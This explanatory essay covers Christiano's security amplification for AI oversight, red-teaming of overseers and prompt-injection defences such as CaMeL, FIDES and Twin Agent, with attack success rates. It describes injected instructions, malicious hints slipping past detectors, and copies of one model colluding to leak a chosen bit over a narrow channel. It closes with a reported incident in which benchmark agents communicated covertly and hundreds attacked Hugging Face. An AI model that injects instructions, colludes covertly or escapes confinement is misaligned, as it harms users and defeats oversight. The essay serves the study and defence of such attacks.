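Results on LongCoT-Mini, a test of long chains of reasoning, showed the same dependence. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 38.7% of the problems by itself and 50.6% with the recursive scheme. On the mathematics problems, however, the scheme lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With added hints on how to break the problems up, the model reached 32.0% in mathematics and 65.6% overall.

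Zhang and colleagues also tested a deliberate shift between training and use. They trained a small model within the recursive scheme to find and reproduce two passages in texts of 64,000 tokens. It then handled texts of a million tokens with eight passages. These texts were about sixteen times as long as the training texts, but the individual calls may have looked much the same as in training.

None of this isolates the effect of a model's context, because the recursive scheme also lets the model run code and make more calls. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a recursive model that makes a cleaner comparison possible. The model can pause its work and call a fresh copy of itself on a subproblem. The copy starts with only the subproblem and returns only its answer.

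In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two identical small Transformers on the same calculations, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. One network read the record of every step so far, and the other read only the subproblem it was working on. Isolation gains very little if deployment matches training. When the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, the isolated network needed fewer examples, but the other caught up with enough data. The paper also proves that, for an idealised Transformer, a network that reads everything can imitate an isolated one with little overhead.

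The results changed when the test problems needed longer records than any in training. On records up to a quarter longer, the isolated network got 99.3% right and the network that read everything got 79.0%. At one and a half to two times the training length, they got 99.6% and 14.2%. On even longer records, the network that read everything scored between 6% and 11%, about what it would get by picking one of ten digits at random.

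Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts. Suppose a network sees the whole brochure along with the subquery, and in every training brochure the right answer happens to be the last number on page 7. Copying that number is a simpler rule than working out the pump's output, and it fits the training data equally well. Training tends to favour simple rules, so the network may learn to copy, and it will then fail on brochures with a different layout. A network that sees only the pump's power and the depth of the well cannot learn this shortcut, because it never sees the brochure.

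A model that can see everything may learn to depend on things unrelated to its own subquery, and those are likely to change between training and deployment. Reducing that risk is a better answer than the length of the messages alone to the commenter who asked what the "game of telephone" achieved.

The researchers prove a guarantee for the isolated case. If a model correctly answers every subproblem in training and its answers depend only on its input, it will answer those subproblems correctly again, whatever larger problem surrounds them. The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems, for which the ratio bound is also uninformative. In the experiment, the isolated network dropped to 76.4% on records more than five times the training length, where some subproblems were also longer than any it had trained on.

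## How small inputs are meant to keep attacks out

Keeping queries familiar protects agents from accidental failures. It protects them less against someone who chooses the input, such as the pump manufacturer who planted a sentence in the brochure. Even if an agent fails on only one query in a million, a manufacturer who knows that query could make the agent fail every day by sending it again.

Inputs that fool human judgement can also arise without an attacker. Suppose a model searches a million recommendations for the one that the council member would rate highest. If ten are terrible but would strike her as brilliant, the search will probably return one of those ten. Christiano expected any strong search for human approval to find inputs on which human judgement fails, and he pointed out that a model trained to imitate people would inherit the same weaknesses.

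As a remedy, he proposed security amplification, which combines agents so that an input that makes the group misbehave is harder to find than one that works on a single agent. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty. If an attack on one agent takes an hour to find and each round doubles that time, finding one after 20 rounds takes about 120 years, compared with 21 hours if each round only adds an hour.

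### Why more copies don't help

Some failures happen at random. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to destroy the world. If three copies of him voted on every decision and each failed independently at that rate, a majority would fail about three times in a trillion, because two copies would have to fail at the same time. This use of voting is called reliability amplification.

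An attack makes the copies fail together. Suppose the manufacturer's sentence works on a copy 90% of the time. If three copies read it and vote, the majority obeys it 97.2% of the time. Voting helps only when each copy fails less than half the time, so here it does harm. To benefit from several copies, the designer has to show them different things, ideally so that no copy reads the whole sentence.

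### Splitting queries until they are safe

Christiano's argument starts from a measure of how complex a query is. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest query that corrupts a single agent. Some queries are too simple to split further, so agents have to answer them directly. Let k_0 be the highest complexity among those. If k_A is greater than k_0, a group can split every dangerous query into pieces below k_A, and by definition none of those pieces is an attack.

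Suppose attacks begin at 40 units, agents must directly answer queries of up to 20 units, and every split yields pieces at least 5 units simpler. After 53 successive splits, a 300-unit query is reduced to pieces of 35 units or less. With meta-execution, agents can make these splits without reading the query, because they pass on pointers to it. However, each split must reduce complexity by some minimum amount. If the first split saved 5 units, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, the pieces would never get below 290 units.

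Nobody could do the whole decomposition at once, because if each query splits into 16, 53 successive splits produce nearly 10^64 pieces. Christiano would therefore proceed in rounds. One round might produce a model that handles sentences by splitting them into words. The next would split a thousand-word message into sentences and give each sentence to a copy of that model. Each new model should be harder to attack than the agents it came from.

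He warned that these rounds remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. The learning process can add new ones, which designers must address separately. If k_A is below k_0, splitting can't protect the scheme, because the queries that agents have to read directly then include at least one attack.

### A measure based on harmless questions

Christiano judges a query's complexity by how likely it is that the query would come up if nobody meant any harm. Length would be a poor measure, because a short phrase might corrupt an agent that could safely read a long shopping list.

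He imagines choosing at random among all the ways he might pick a query without being actively evil. He might type a random string, ask about an event in his own life, or flip coins to work his way down a hierarchy of topics. One method that matters for the argument, which he would use about half the time, is to draw a query in this same random way, look at the subqueries that come up in answering it, and pick one of those.

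µ(Q) is the probability that this process ends up asking Q, and the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in about a billion draws has 30. Each extra bit doubles the average number of draws needed to get the query.

Christiano also defines complexity for a source that produces many queries. If η(Q) is the probability that the source produces Q, its complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries. This is the logarithm of the ratio M in the bound on deployment failures, with µ as the training distribution. M is roughly the number of harmless queries one would have to draw to get one that could pass for the source's. Because a single unusual query can make M very large, he suggested that ignoring a small share ε of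 the source's output might be more useful.

The purpose of k(Q) is to separate queries that agents may read from queries they must never see. It does not measure how hard an attack is to write, because the manufacturer doesn't draw queries from µ, and a skilled copywriter might produce a 500-bit attack in an afternoon. Whatever query goes in at the top, each agent should receive only queries so ordinary that a harmless process would soon have asked them too. If none of those queries is an attack, even a skilled copywriter cannot get an attack through to an agent.

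Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition and expected that someone could improve it. He thought the important ingredient was splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions connects to a much larger set of parent questions. The mathematics of a single split shows why this matters.

### Why a subquery has to forget its parent

Let N be the number of subqueries that each query leads to. A subquery Q′ can have many possible parents, Q1, Q2 and so on. For example, "How many litres a day do 400 people need?" could come from a question about a pump, a storage tank or a camp for flood victims.

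One way for the random process to arrive at Q′ is to decide to ask a subquery (probability 1/2), draw one of the parents (probability µ(Qi)) and then pick Q′ from that parent's N subqueries (probability 1/N). Adding this up over all the parents gives

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q1) + µ(Q2) + …] / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this when µ(Q) is less than 1/(2N) of the total for all possible parents. For the guarantee to hold, the actual parent must therefore have a probability of less than 1 in 2N to someone who sees only the subquery. With N = 16 subqueries per query, that is less than 1 in 32, or 2^-5, so the subquery must leave out more than 5 bits of information about its parent.

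If a subquery has 1,024 equally likely parents, each with a probability of 2^−30, their total probability is 2^10 × 2^−30 = 2^−20. Dividing by 32 gives the subquery a probability of at least 2^−25, so its complexity is at most 25 bits, compared with 30 for each parent. The subquery discards 10 bits of information about its parent. Five of them offset the division by 32, and the other five make the subquery simpler. The table shows the results for other numbers of parents.

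| Equally likely parents | Information discarded | µ(Q′) is at least | Complexity of Q′, if each parent has 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2^−35 | At most 35 bits |
| 32 | 5 bits | 2^−30 | At most 30 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 2^−25 | At most 25 bits |
| 32,768 | 15 bits | 2^−20 | At most 20 bits |

If the council member pastes the council's full question into every subquery, each subquery has only one possible parent. The formula then allows a subquery to be more complex than its parent, and the argument for safety fails. This is a more specific reason to hide the parent's question than keeping messages short.

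The real situation may be better than the table suggests, because a simple question such as the one about 400 people can come up in many ways besides splitting a larger one, which makes µ(Q′) larger. But the formula covers only the questions that agents pass down. Agents also read replies, so if the copy that studied the brochure quotes the manufacturer's sentence in its reply, its parent reads the attack too. Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer avoids this by applying the same limit to answers as to questions.

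### How many queries people can test

People can test whether simple queries are safe. Christiano imagined a careful overseer, such as a thoughtful AI researcher briefed by colleagues on every danger they could think of. A red team, which looks for inputs that break a system, would then try to corrupt that person.

A tester who comes up with a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 a year, so 10^8 queries would take 500 person-years. But Christiano guessed that testers looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the work to between six months and 50 years for one person. A program could also generate many candidates, leaving the testers to try only the promising ones. He concluded that testing the equivalent of 10^8 random queries looked easy, and that red teams could do it as part of collecting the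 training data.

Christiano would have been surprised if such a search had found an attack on a careful overseer, and he thought people could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. He felt safe with 10^8 queries, which correspond to a complexity of about 27 bits, and unsafe with 10^30, which correspond to about 100 bits. In the example with 1,024 parents, the 25-bit subquery is just inside the range he trusted, but its 30-bit parent is outside it.

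Christiano uses the two numbers to count queries drawn from µ, while Saunders uses the same numbers to count the different inputs in a fixed set that the overseer is allowed to read. In a sample of 10^8 draws, a query with a probability of 1% turns up about a million times, and one with a probability of one in a billion probably doesn't turn up at all. Even if an allowed set had exactly 10^8 members, all equally likely, 10^8 random draws would miss about 37% of them, whereas checking every input in turn would miss none. A complete check could rule out every attack in the set, provided that the overseer always reacts the same way to the same input, as a lookup table does.

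### What a clean sample rules out

If testers draw 10^8 queries from µ and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks have a total probability below 3 in 10^8. No single attack can then be more probable than that, so every attack has a complexity of at least 25 bits. The argument needs a lower limit on k_A, and this test provides one.

The sample does not show how many attacks there are above that limit. Nine times out of ten, a sample of this size would miss an attack with a probability of one in a billion. There could be a vast number of attacks at 60 bits, and a larger sample would not help in practice, because finding one particular query at 60 bits takes about 10^18 draws.

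Even if the probability that a query drawn from µ is an attack is below 3 in 10^8, attacks can matter in a large tree. If the agents together read a million queries drawn from µ, the chance that at least one is an attack is at most 3%, but for 100 million queries that limit rises to 95%. The queries in a real tree also don't come from µ. If some are 1,000 times as common in the tree as they are under µ, the expected number of attacks could be 1,000 times as high.

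A red team can find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling only if its testers look in the right places. If no one on the team thinks of a particular type of attack, a directed search may be worse at finding it than random sampling.

### A phrase that breaks the agent

Christiano tested his proposal on several imaginary weaknesses. In the simplest case, an agent fails badly whenever it sees a particular unusual phrase. In a harder version, merely thinking of the phrase is enough, so an agent that reads most of it and guesses the rest also fails. The defence has to work even if the people defending the system never discover the phrase, because attackers may be smarter than they are.

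If the phrase appears in the input, agents can parse it piece by piece, as in Christiano's sketch for the 20-word sentence, so none of them has to read it whole.

The agents still write many messages of their own, and an attacker might design an input that leads one of them to produce the phrase. Christiano proposes that agents vary their wording at random. If an agent chooses each of six words from four equally good options, any particular wording has a 1 in 4,096 chance of appearing. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the agent is likely to write the phrase despite trying to be unpredictable, which is probably much harder than printing it in a brochure.

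A large tree will still occasionally produce rare phrases. As long as each appearance is unlikely and affects few agents, reliability amplification can handle the resulting failures, which are random again. If the phrase that causes an agent to fail is an ordinary one that agents can't avoid using, this defence is useless. Christiano accepted that security amplification can only start from an agent that is already fairly secure.

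### An argument that convinces everyone

Splitting a text into words doesn't help against an argument that is far more convincing than it should be, because the group eventually has to decide whether the argument is right. Christiano hoped that agents could judge even the argument piece by piece, for example by asking whether conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3 instead of opening all three and going by gut feeling. He didn't know whether people could judge arguments this way and considered it a question for experiments.

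He also needed to say what makes an argument unreasonably convincing. Suppose someone tells the council member that she will hear an argument from a certain source, judge it correctly and come to believe that the pump is a good buy. She can accept that conclusion right away. So if she would reject the conclusion after learning exactly how she came to be convinced, she judged the argument incorrectly.

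A group of agents could accept a bad argument in two ways. One agent may have accepted a bad step, which another round of amplification can split further. Or every step may look fine even though the chain as a whole shouldn't have convinced anyone. For example, an attacker might find an argument that convinces a council member, and that still convinces her when she reviews an outline of her reasoning and then an outline of that review. Further rounds of amplification would not make such an argument harder to find.

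Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example of an unreasonable argument that survives every review. He also doubted that "unreasonable" was the right word for such an argument, since people would be accepting it for reasons they endorse. But that objection only concerns the word. If the argument leads the council to choose a pump that can't lift water from 60 metres, the village has no water, however carefully the council reviewed the argument.

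### An intuition nobody can explain

Some judgements can't be split. A person may answer a question in 20 seconds and be right most of the time, with no idea how she did it. An attacker could make an important decision depend on a case where her intuition fails. Christiano's example is a disturbing thought experiment that makes a person panic and answer irrationally.

The agents around her can limit the damage. They can ask the same question many times with the names, numbers and order changed, which exposes reactions that depend on one particular wording. They can check, without answering the question, whether there is reason to distrust intuition in this case. They can also treat her reaction as one piece of evidence among several, so that a sudden conviction that the purchase is extremely urgent doesn't settle the matter.

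If a reaction survives all of these checks, Christiano thought it unclear why anyone should call it a weakness. This is hard to accept in general, because varying a question exposes unstable intuitions but can't distinguish a consistent mistake from knowledge. For example, many people have a poor sense of the difference between a million and a billion, and changing the names and the order of a question won't reveal it.

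Christiano called his discussion of these cases vague and intuitive, and suggested testing the claims with people. Someone could pick a simple idea and check whether a group can make good decisions without any member encountering it, even when an opponent writes the inputs. He had spent part of a summer playing with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him significantly more optimistic about the general approach.

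### Safe pieces can add up to a harmful program

All of this concerns the input to one agent, but a commenter in the discussion of Christiano's prize argued that a group can be open to attack even if none of its members is. Ought noted that agents with pointers can together carry out any computation. The commenter worried that a group able to answer general questions might therefore also run a program hidden in its input, much as a computer runs whatever software someone installs.

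In the pump case, the brochure might contain hundreds of harmless-looking definitions and lookup rules. Each agent follows one rule, as a helpful agent would, and none of them reads anything manipulative. Together, the rules make the group recommend the pump whatever the survey of the well shows, so the manufacturer has attacked the group without corrupting any individual agent.

The commenter's evidence came from ordinary software, where many systems can run arbitrary programs although nobody designed them to. In one known type of attack, intruders get a program to run fragments of its existing code in a new order. This can be enough to make the program do anything they want, even though they add no code of their own.

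A group that can run any program doesn't have to run the ones it finds in its input. It could treat the brochure's rules as claims to check rather than instructions to follow. But the commenter expected this to be difficult in a system meant to handle all kinds of questions. The fallback would be to accept the risk and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or rarely work.

Christiano gave a partial answer in another discussion of scientific theories too intricate for any one agent to grasp. Such a theory might turn out to be a program with aims of its own. He argued that the program would have to reason about how to subvert the group, and that the group could look for this reasoning before trusting the theory, if agents can split up the inspection. The inspection would need only searches easier than the program's own, so it shouldn't lead to an endless series of inspections.

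Inspection works better for a program that schemes than for the brochure. The manufacturer has already worked out how to mislead the council, and the brochure's rules only carry out that plan, so inspectors who look for scheming in the rules would find none. They would have to notice that the rules produce the same recommendation whatever the facts about the well.

### Agents that can't see the purpose

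The same commenter credited Saunders with the point that showing each agent less may make the system as a whole worse at detecting and avoiding malicious inputs, even if it makes individual agents more secure.

A subquery is certain to be simpler than its parent only if the agent that receives it can't guess the parent. But then the agent also can't tell whether the parent is malicious. If one of the 1,024 equally likely parents is malicious, the agent has no reason to refuse, since it would turn away 1,023 honest requests for every malicious one. People who misuse AI systems have exploited the same limitation by dividing harmful projects into requests that each look innocent.

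One defence is to make detecting attacks a separate task. Before answering, the group could ask "Does #1 try to influence whoever reads it?" and split up that question as it would any other. This fits Christiano's suggestion that agents examine the meaning of an input abstractly to find reasons for distrust. The defence works only if agents think to ask the question and their short descriptions preserve whatever made the whole input suspicious. An experienced council member might sense that something is off about a brochure long before she can say what, and whatever made her suspicious could easily get lost when 50 agents each describe one paragraph.

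### A group can be worse than its members

Christiano himself raised another difficulty, that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if every member is. One danger is memetic selection, which Hubinger also mentions. Over a long computation, the messages that survive may be those best at getting copied, and some might work against the group's operators. For example, if agents always forward anything marked as a safety warning, a false warning will travel as far as a true one. Christiano thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably solve the problem of group corrigibility, but he found the subject confusing and lacked tools for analysing it.

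The other danger comes from a sequence of sensible steps. An agent might ask what the council wants and learn that it wants a reliable water supply. It might then ask which plan is best according to those values. That plan may include a contract that the council can never cancel, because cancelling it would make the supply less reliable. The plan would then take control away from the council even though no agent meant to do so.

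Christiano would change the second question to something like "Given our best guess about what the council wants, what should we do?" The agents answering this can allow for the guess being wrong and decide to go back and ask. He thought answering the original question would never be reliably corrigible, even with an excellent model of what the user wants. An agent that plans backwards from a goal should also recognise and reject a step whose point is to stop people from interfering.

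The difference is subtle enough that Wei Dai and another participant, who had both studied the proposal closely, misunderstood the example. Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. An overseer who writes thousands of subqueries could easily choose the wrong form by accident. Christiano agreed that being sensible isn't enough and that people would have to understand which kinds of planning cause trouble. He placed his hope mainly in future theoretical progress. He thought remaining corrigible throughout a computation looked feasible but wasn't sure, and he expected it to require a larger tree for the same quality of answers.

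Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected on more basic grounds in an exchange with Christiano that MIRI published. He compared the agents to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who understands no Chinese but produces fluent replies by following written rules. The room as a whole might order a meal in Chinese, but the man's own taste in food has no influence on the order. Yudkowsky argued that if a group understands something none of its members do, it doesn't inherit their good intentions. He couldn't see how a large group of agents of modest ability would produce a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running the code of an advanced AI they didn't understand.

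Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them creates pressure towards bad results, such as a search for whatever scores best. He planned to start with weak agents that lack such pressure, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding that pressure, and repeat. When a critic later accused him of claiming that he had already removed this pressure, Christiano answered that removing it was a goal. He also listed pressures he was still struggling with, including people's deliberate planning and the spread of ideas through a group.

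His reply relies on the method of combining agents, and smaller inputs increase that reliance. The agent that searches for the lowest quote needs a table of only seven entries. An attacker can hardly corrupt it, but it also can't notice or object if the search serves a bad purpose. If all agents are like that, any good judgement in the system has to come from how the tables are combined, and the argument about k_A and k_0 doesn't cover that.

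### Christiano's later doubts about meta-execution

Christiano first published his case for amplifying security through meta-execution in October 2016. At the time, he was most unsure whether meta-execution could work at all without losing alignment, and he expected it to be hard to tell whether it improved security. In a note he added later, he still called the basic approach plausible but wrote that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

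He gave no reasons in the note, but his remarks about corrigible groups suggest one. He had come to think that following the procedure sensibly isn't enough and that overseers also need to know which questions lead to dangerous planning. Another possible reason is that agents limited to tiny inputs lose abilities they can recover only by learning from outside sources, which exposes them to attacks again. Either reason would explain the words "on its own", but both are guesses.

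Years later, a reader searched the online forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found a single passing mention in three years. The reader asked whether people no longer thought the problem was important, had run out of ideas, or were too few in number. Another participant thought the approach amounted to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and doubted that it would necessarily behave well.

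## Whether isolation protects current language-model agents

Security amplification attracted little further work, but a practical version of the same problem is now common. Language-model agents read people's email, browse the web and run commands, and anyone who can write text that such an agent reads can hide instructions in it. The pump manufacturer's planted sentence is an example of this attack, called prompt injection. Security researchers have responded by building agents in which the model that takes actions never reads untrusted text. They have also measured how often attacks still succeed. These measurements are the closest thing to a test of the claim that restricting models to small inputs keeps attacks out.

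Isolating current agents does not test amplification itself, because developers restrict what each call to an existing model can see rather than training the model by amplification. They also protect only one planner, whereas amplification needs to protect every overseer in a tree. Their definition of an attack is narrower too. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt injection as an input that makes a model deviate from its task, which excludes false information that misleads a model still doing its job.

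### One model plans, another reads

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic design in 2023 under the name "Dual LLM pattern". A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its output goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool but cannot read. An ordinary program fills in the contents when the tool runs, so the variable works much like a pointer in meta-execution.

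A planner that can never open the variable holding an email can forward the email or have it summarised, but it can't choose its actions based on what the email says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls tasks that require such choices data dependent. In FIDES, the system it presents, the planner can query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and then open the variable holding that answer. This resembles low-bandwidth oversight, because the outside information the planner reads is limited to a small set of possible answers.

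In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check her three latest emails and add any meeting they request to her calendar. Suppose one of the emails also contains an instruction to forward her private messages to a stranger.

| What the planner does | What it sees afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fetches the three emails | The name of a variable, #1 |
| Asks the quarantined model whether #1 contains a meeting request, and allows only yes or no | The name of a variable, #2 |
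| Opens #2 | "Yes" |
| Asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | The name of a variable, #3 |
| Tells the calendar tool to create an event from #3 | That the event exists |

The quarantined model may well try to follow the planted instruction, but it has no tool for sending email. It can only return yes or no to the planner, and neither answer leads the planner to forward anything.

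FIDES also labels each piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may allow a bank transfer only if the planner decided on it without reading untrusted data. The policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, because hostile text can influence the planner by only one bit through such an answer.

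### Four defences and what they cost

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has a privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads untrusted text. The system then checks individual tool calls based on where their data came from, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains.

Jacob and colleagues instead let the quarantined model send information back while the agent works, but only as numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Their calendar agent turns emails into a list of one-hour slots. Their bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the fix's size and a list of suspicious lines of code.

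The most promising follow-up replaces fixed types with very short texts. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Safe Agent, which has the tools, with an Explore Agent, which reads the untrusted text. Before each step, the Explore Agent can send a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in some tests. It has access to everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply missing information. A separate model blocks hints that look like prompt injections.

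The table compares each defended agent with an undefended one. Three of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work, travel booking, banking and messaging. The two bug-fixing tests use different selections of real software bugs.

| Defence and test | Model | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Successful attacks, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9%, 30.9% | 41.5%, 0% |
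| FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84%, 50% | 152 attacks, none |
| Fixed types, shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Fixed types, calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixed types, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |
| Twin Agent, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9%, 62.9% | 41.5%, 0.1% |
| Twin Agent, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2%, 62.5% | 97.0%, 0% |

The CaMeL figures come from Hu and colleagues, who let CaMeL retry a failed plan 3 times instead of 10 to save computation. According to them, the completion rate in CaMeL's own paper is about 35%. The FIDES completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four environments.

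Isolation reduces an agent's performance more when more of the task is in the untrusted text. A calendar agent needs little more than a time, which fits into a list of slots, and its performance didn't drop. A bug report contains explanations that don't fit into any list, and there the typed design succeeded a third less often. Hu and colleagues also tested complete separation, in which the bug-fixing agent received nothing from the report. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed none of the 232 bugs.

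Some tasks failed because of the policy itself. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES blocks. Other tasks failed because the model mixed up variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so better models should recover some of the tasks lost to isolation.

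Separation gave FIDES less protection without policy checks to enforce it. When Costa and colleagues switched off the checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open a variable full of hostile text and then keep acting. No attacks succeeded against a simpler planner that could never open variables, even without checks, but it completed only about 47% of tasks.

### How much the zeros mean

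A score of zero is less impressive if the attacks are weak, and most of these tests use fixed attacks written in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but attacks generated by AutoDojo got past the filter 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack had succeeded without it. This shows that a defence can reduce a fixed attack's success rate to zero and still let new attacks through. It isn't evidence against isolation, because PIGuard looks for suspicious text and doesn't isolate anything.

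Hu and colleagues tested their design against a stronger attack. They used another model to search for short hints that would make the Safe Agent write a secret code or delete a file. They then added an instruction to the bug report that told the Explore Agent to copy one of those hints. In a separate test, the Explore Agent followed this instruction every time. In full runs on the 232 bugs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of the 232).

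When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 cases another five times each, none of the 55 attacks succeeded. They concluded that the agent's failures were largely random and suggested running it several times and taking a vote. If three runs failed independently at 4.7%, a majority would fail 0.6% of the time. This is reliability amplification, and it works here because the attack, which succeeds 97% of the time without the hint, usually fails with it.

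Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. It is secure only if nobody can fit a successful injection into 100 characters and get it past the detector. Christiano rejected length as a measure of danger because a short phrase might corrupt an agent. Hu and colleagues have evidence that today's strongest models usually need longer attacks, but in their tests both the number of tasks completed and the risk of attack rose as they raised the limit from 50 to 200 characters.

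*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) suggests that most of the protection from isolation comes from denying tools to the agent that reads untrusted text. The test used 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent with GPT-5-mini. When only an agent that didn't handle the untrusted text could use the tools, two attacks succeeded. When the agents passed information in a structured format but had no such separation, 92 succeeded. With both measures, none did.

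This matters for amplification because these defences assume that the reader will be corrupted, so they don't need to hide anything from it. The quarantined model can see the planner's request, and the Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's whole history. Christiano's scheme also hides the parent's question, because it tries to keep every agent, including those at the bottom, from reading an attack. The results in the table provide no evidence on whether this is possible.

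### A wrong value of the right type

Suppose the council's agent asks a quarantined model how many litres a day the pump would lift, and accepts only a whole number in reply. The planted sentence can't make the planner send money to the manufacturer, but it can make the quarantined model answer 24,000 instead of 14,000. The planner will then recommend the pump for reasons that look sound.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states this limit formally for the dual-model design. Hostile text can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one example, an agent uses private notes to reply to a message. An injection gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in the reply, and the agent sends it as planned. Labels can prevent this leak, but since every reply draws on the notes, the monitor has to block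 harmless replies too.

The attack rates in the table leave out most errors of this kind. Jacob and colleagues counted an attack on the calendar agent as successful if private details appeared in its emails, and an attack on the bug-fixing agent as successful if the agent created an extra file. They would not have counted booking the wrong hour or repairing the wrong function. They acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception.

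The shopping agent has some protection because it takes the median of the review scores. If three reviews give 7, 8 and 9 and an attacker changes the 9 to a 0, the median falls only from 8 to 7. A seller who writes most of the reviews can still set the median to anything from 0 to 10.

The bug-fixing agent is more exposed. A planner that has never seen the bug report writes three plans for the repair, and a judge that has seen the report returns the number of the best plan. An attacker can't write a plan, but can try to make the judge pick the worst one. A typed message can also be quite large. Suppose a repository has 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each. Identifying one suspicious region takes about 12 bits for the file, 20 for the first and last lines and 3 for the region's role. A message that gives three regions, the category of bug and the size of the fix carries about 112 bits.

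That is more than the 100 bits at which Christiano no longer felt safe. The agent is probably still hard to attack this way, because nothing prompts the planner to treat a list of line numbers as an instruction. This protection differs from the one Saunders and Christiano had in mind, which relied on people being able to test every possible message. It depends on the planner not searching the list for hidden meanings.

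An agent that sends email or moves money does most of its damage through actions, so a defence that prevents hostile text from determining those actions helps a lot, even if some data values are wrong. A tree of sub-agents that advises a council produces only an answer, so a wrong value alone can account for all the harm it does.

### When both ends want to communicate

The discussion so far has assumed that an attacker could control the reader but not the planner. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) asks how much protection a narrow channel provides if the agents at both ends cooperate against the person who set it up.

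He starts from a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which has to send its owner a bill. The program can hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer can only tell that a bill is roughly right, and 16 amounts would look plausible, each bill can leak four bits of the data. Lampson advised closing such channels and narrowing those that can't be closed.

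Narrowing a channel limits how much information leaks, but Schroeder de Witt argues that it need not limit the harm. Suppose the customer's record contains 10,000 bits. A faulty program that leaks one of them at random will probably reveal something trivial, while a strategic program can use a single bit to tell its owner whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The program doesn't have to explain what the bit means if it and its owner would both pick the same fact as the obvious one to report (a Schelling point in game theory).

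By his account, a limit on capacity still limits harm if the sender isn't strategic, if the two sides have no shared way of singling out a harmful fact, or if the capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact (roughly, the number of bits needed to report it). Stealing a large database takes many bits, so ordinary limits help prevent it. A yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of only one bit. For a loan default that happens to 1% of customers, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and a limit below that would allow almost no communication.

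This argument is about the worst case, and Schroeder de Witt did not run an experiment. He grants that researchers who measure information leaks have long weighted them by what an attacker could gain. He adds that the agents themselves can choose the most damaging fact to leak. He cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without prior agreement, and early evidence that some can hide simple messages in ordinary text.

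If he is right, amplification's sub-agents should find it unusually easy to settle on the same convention, because they are copies of one model. A child could then use the yes-or-no answer that protects an honest planner from a hostile email to send its parent one well-chosen bit of information. Christiano's and Saunders's limits on input size were meant to protect honest agents from bad inputs, not to restrain copies that have started to work together.

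### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started working together. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

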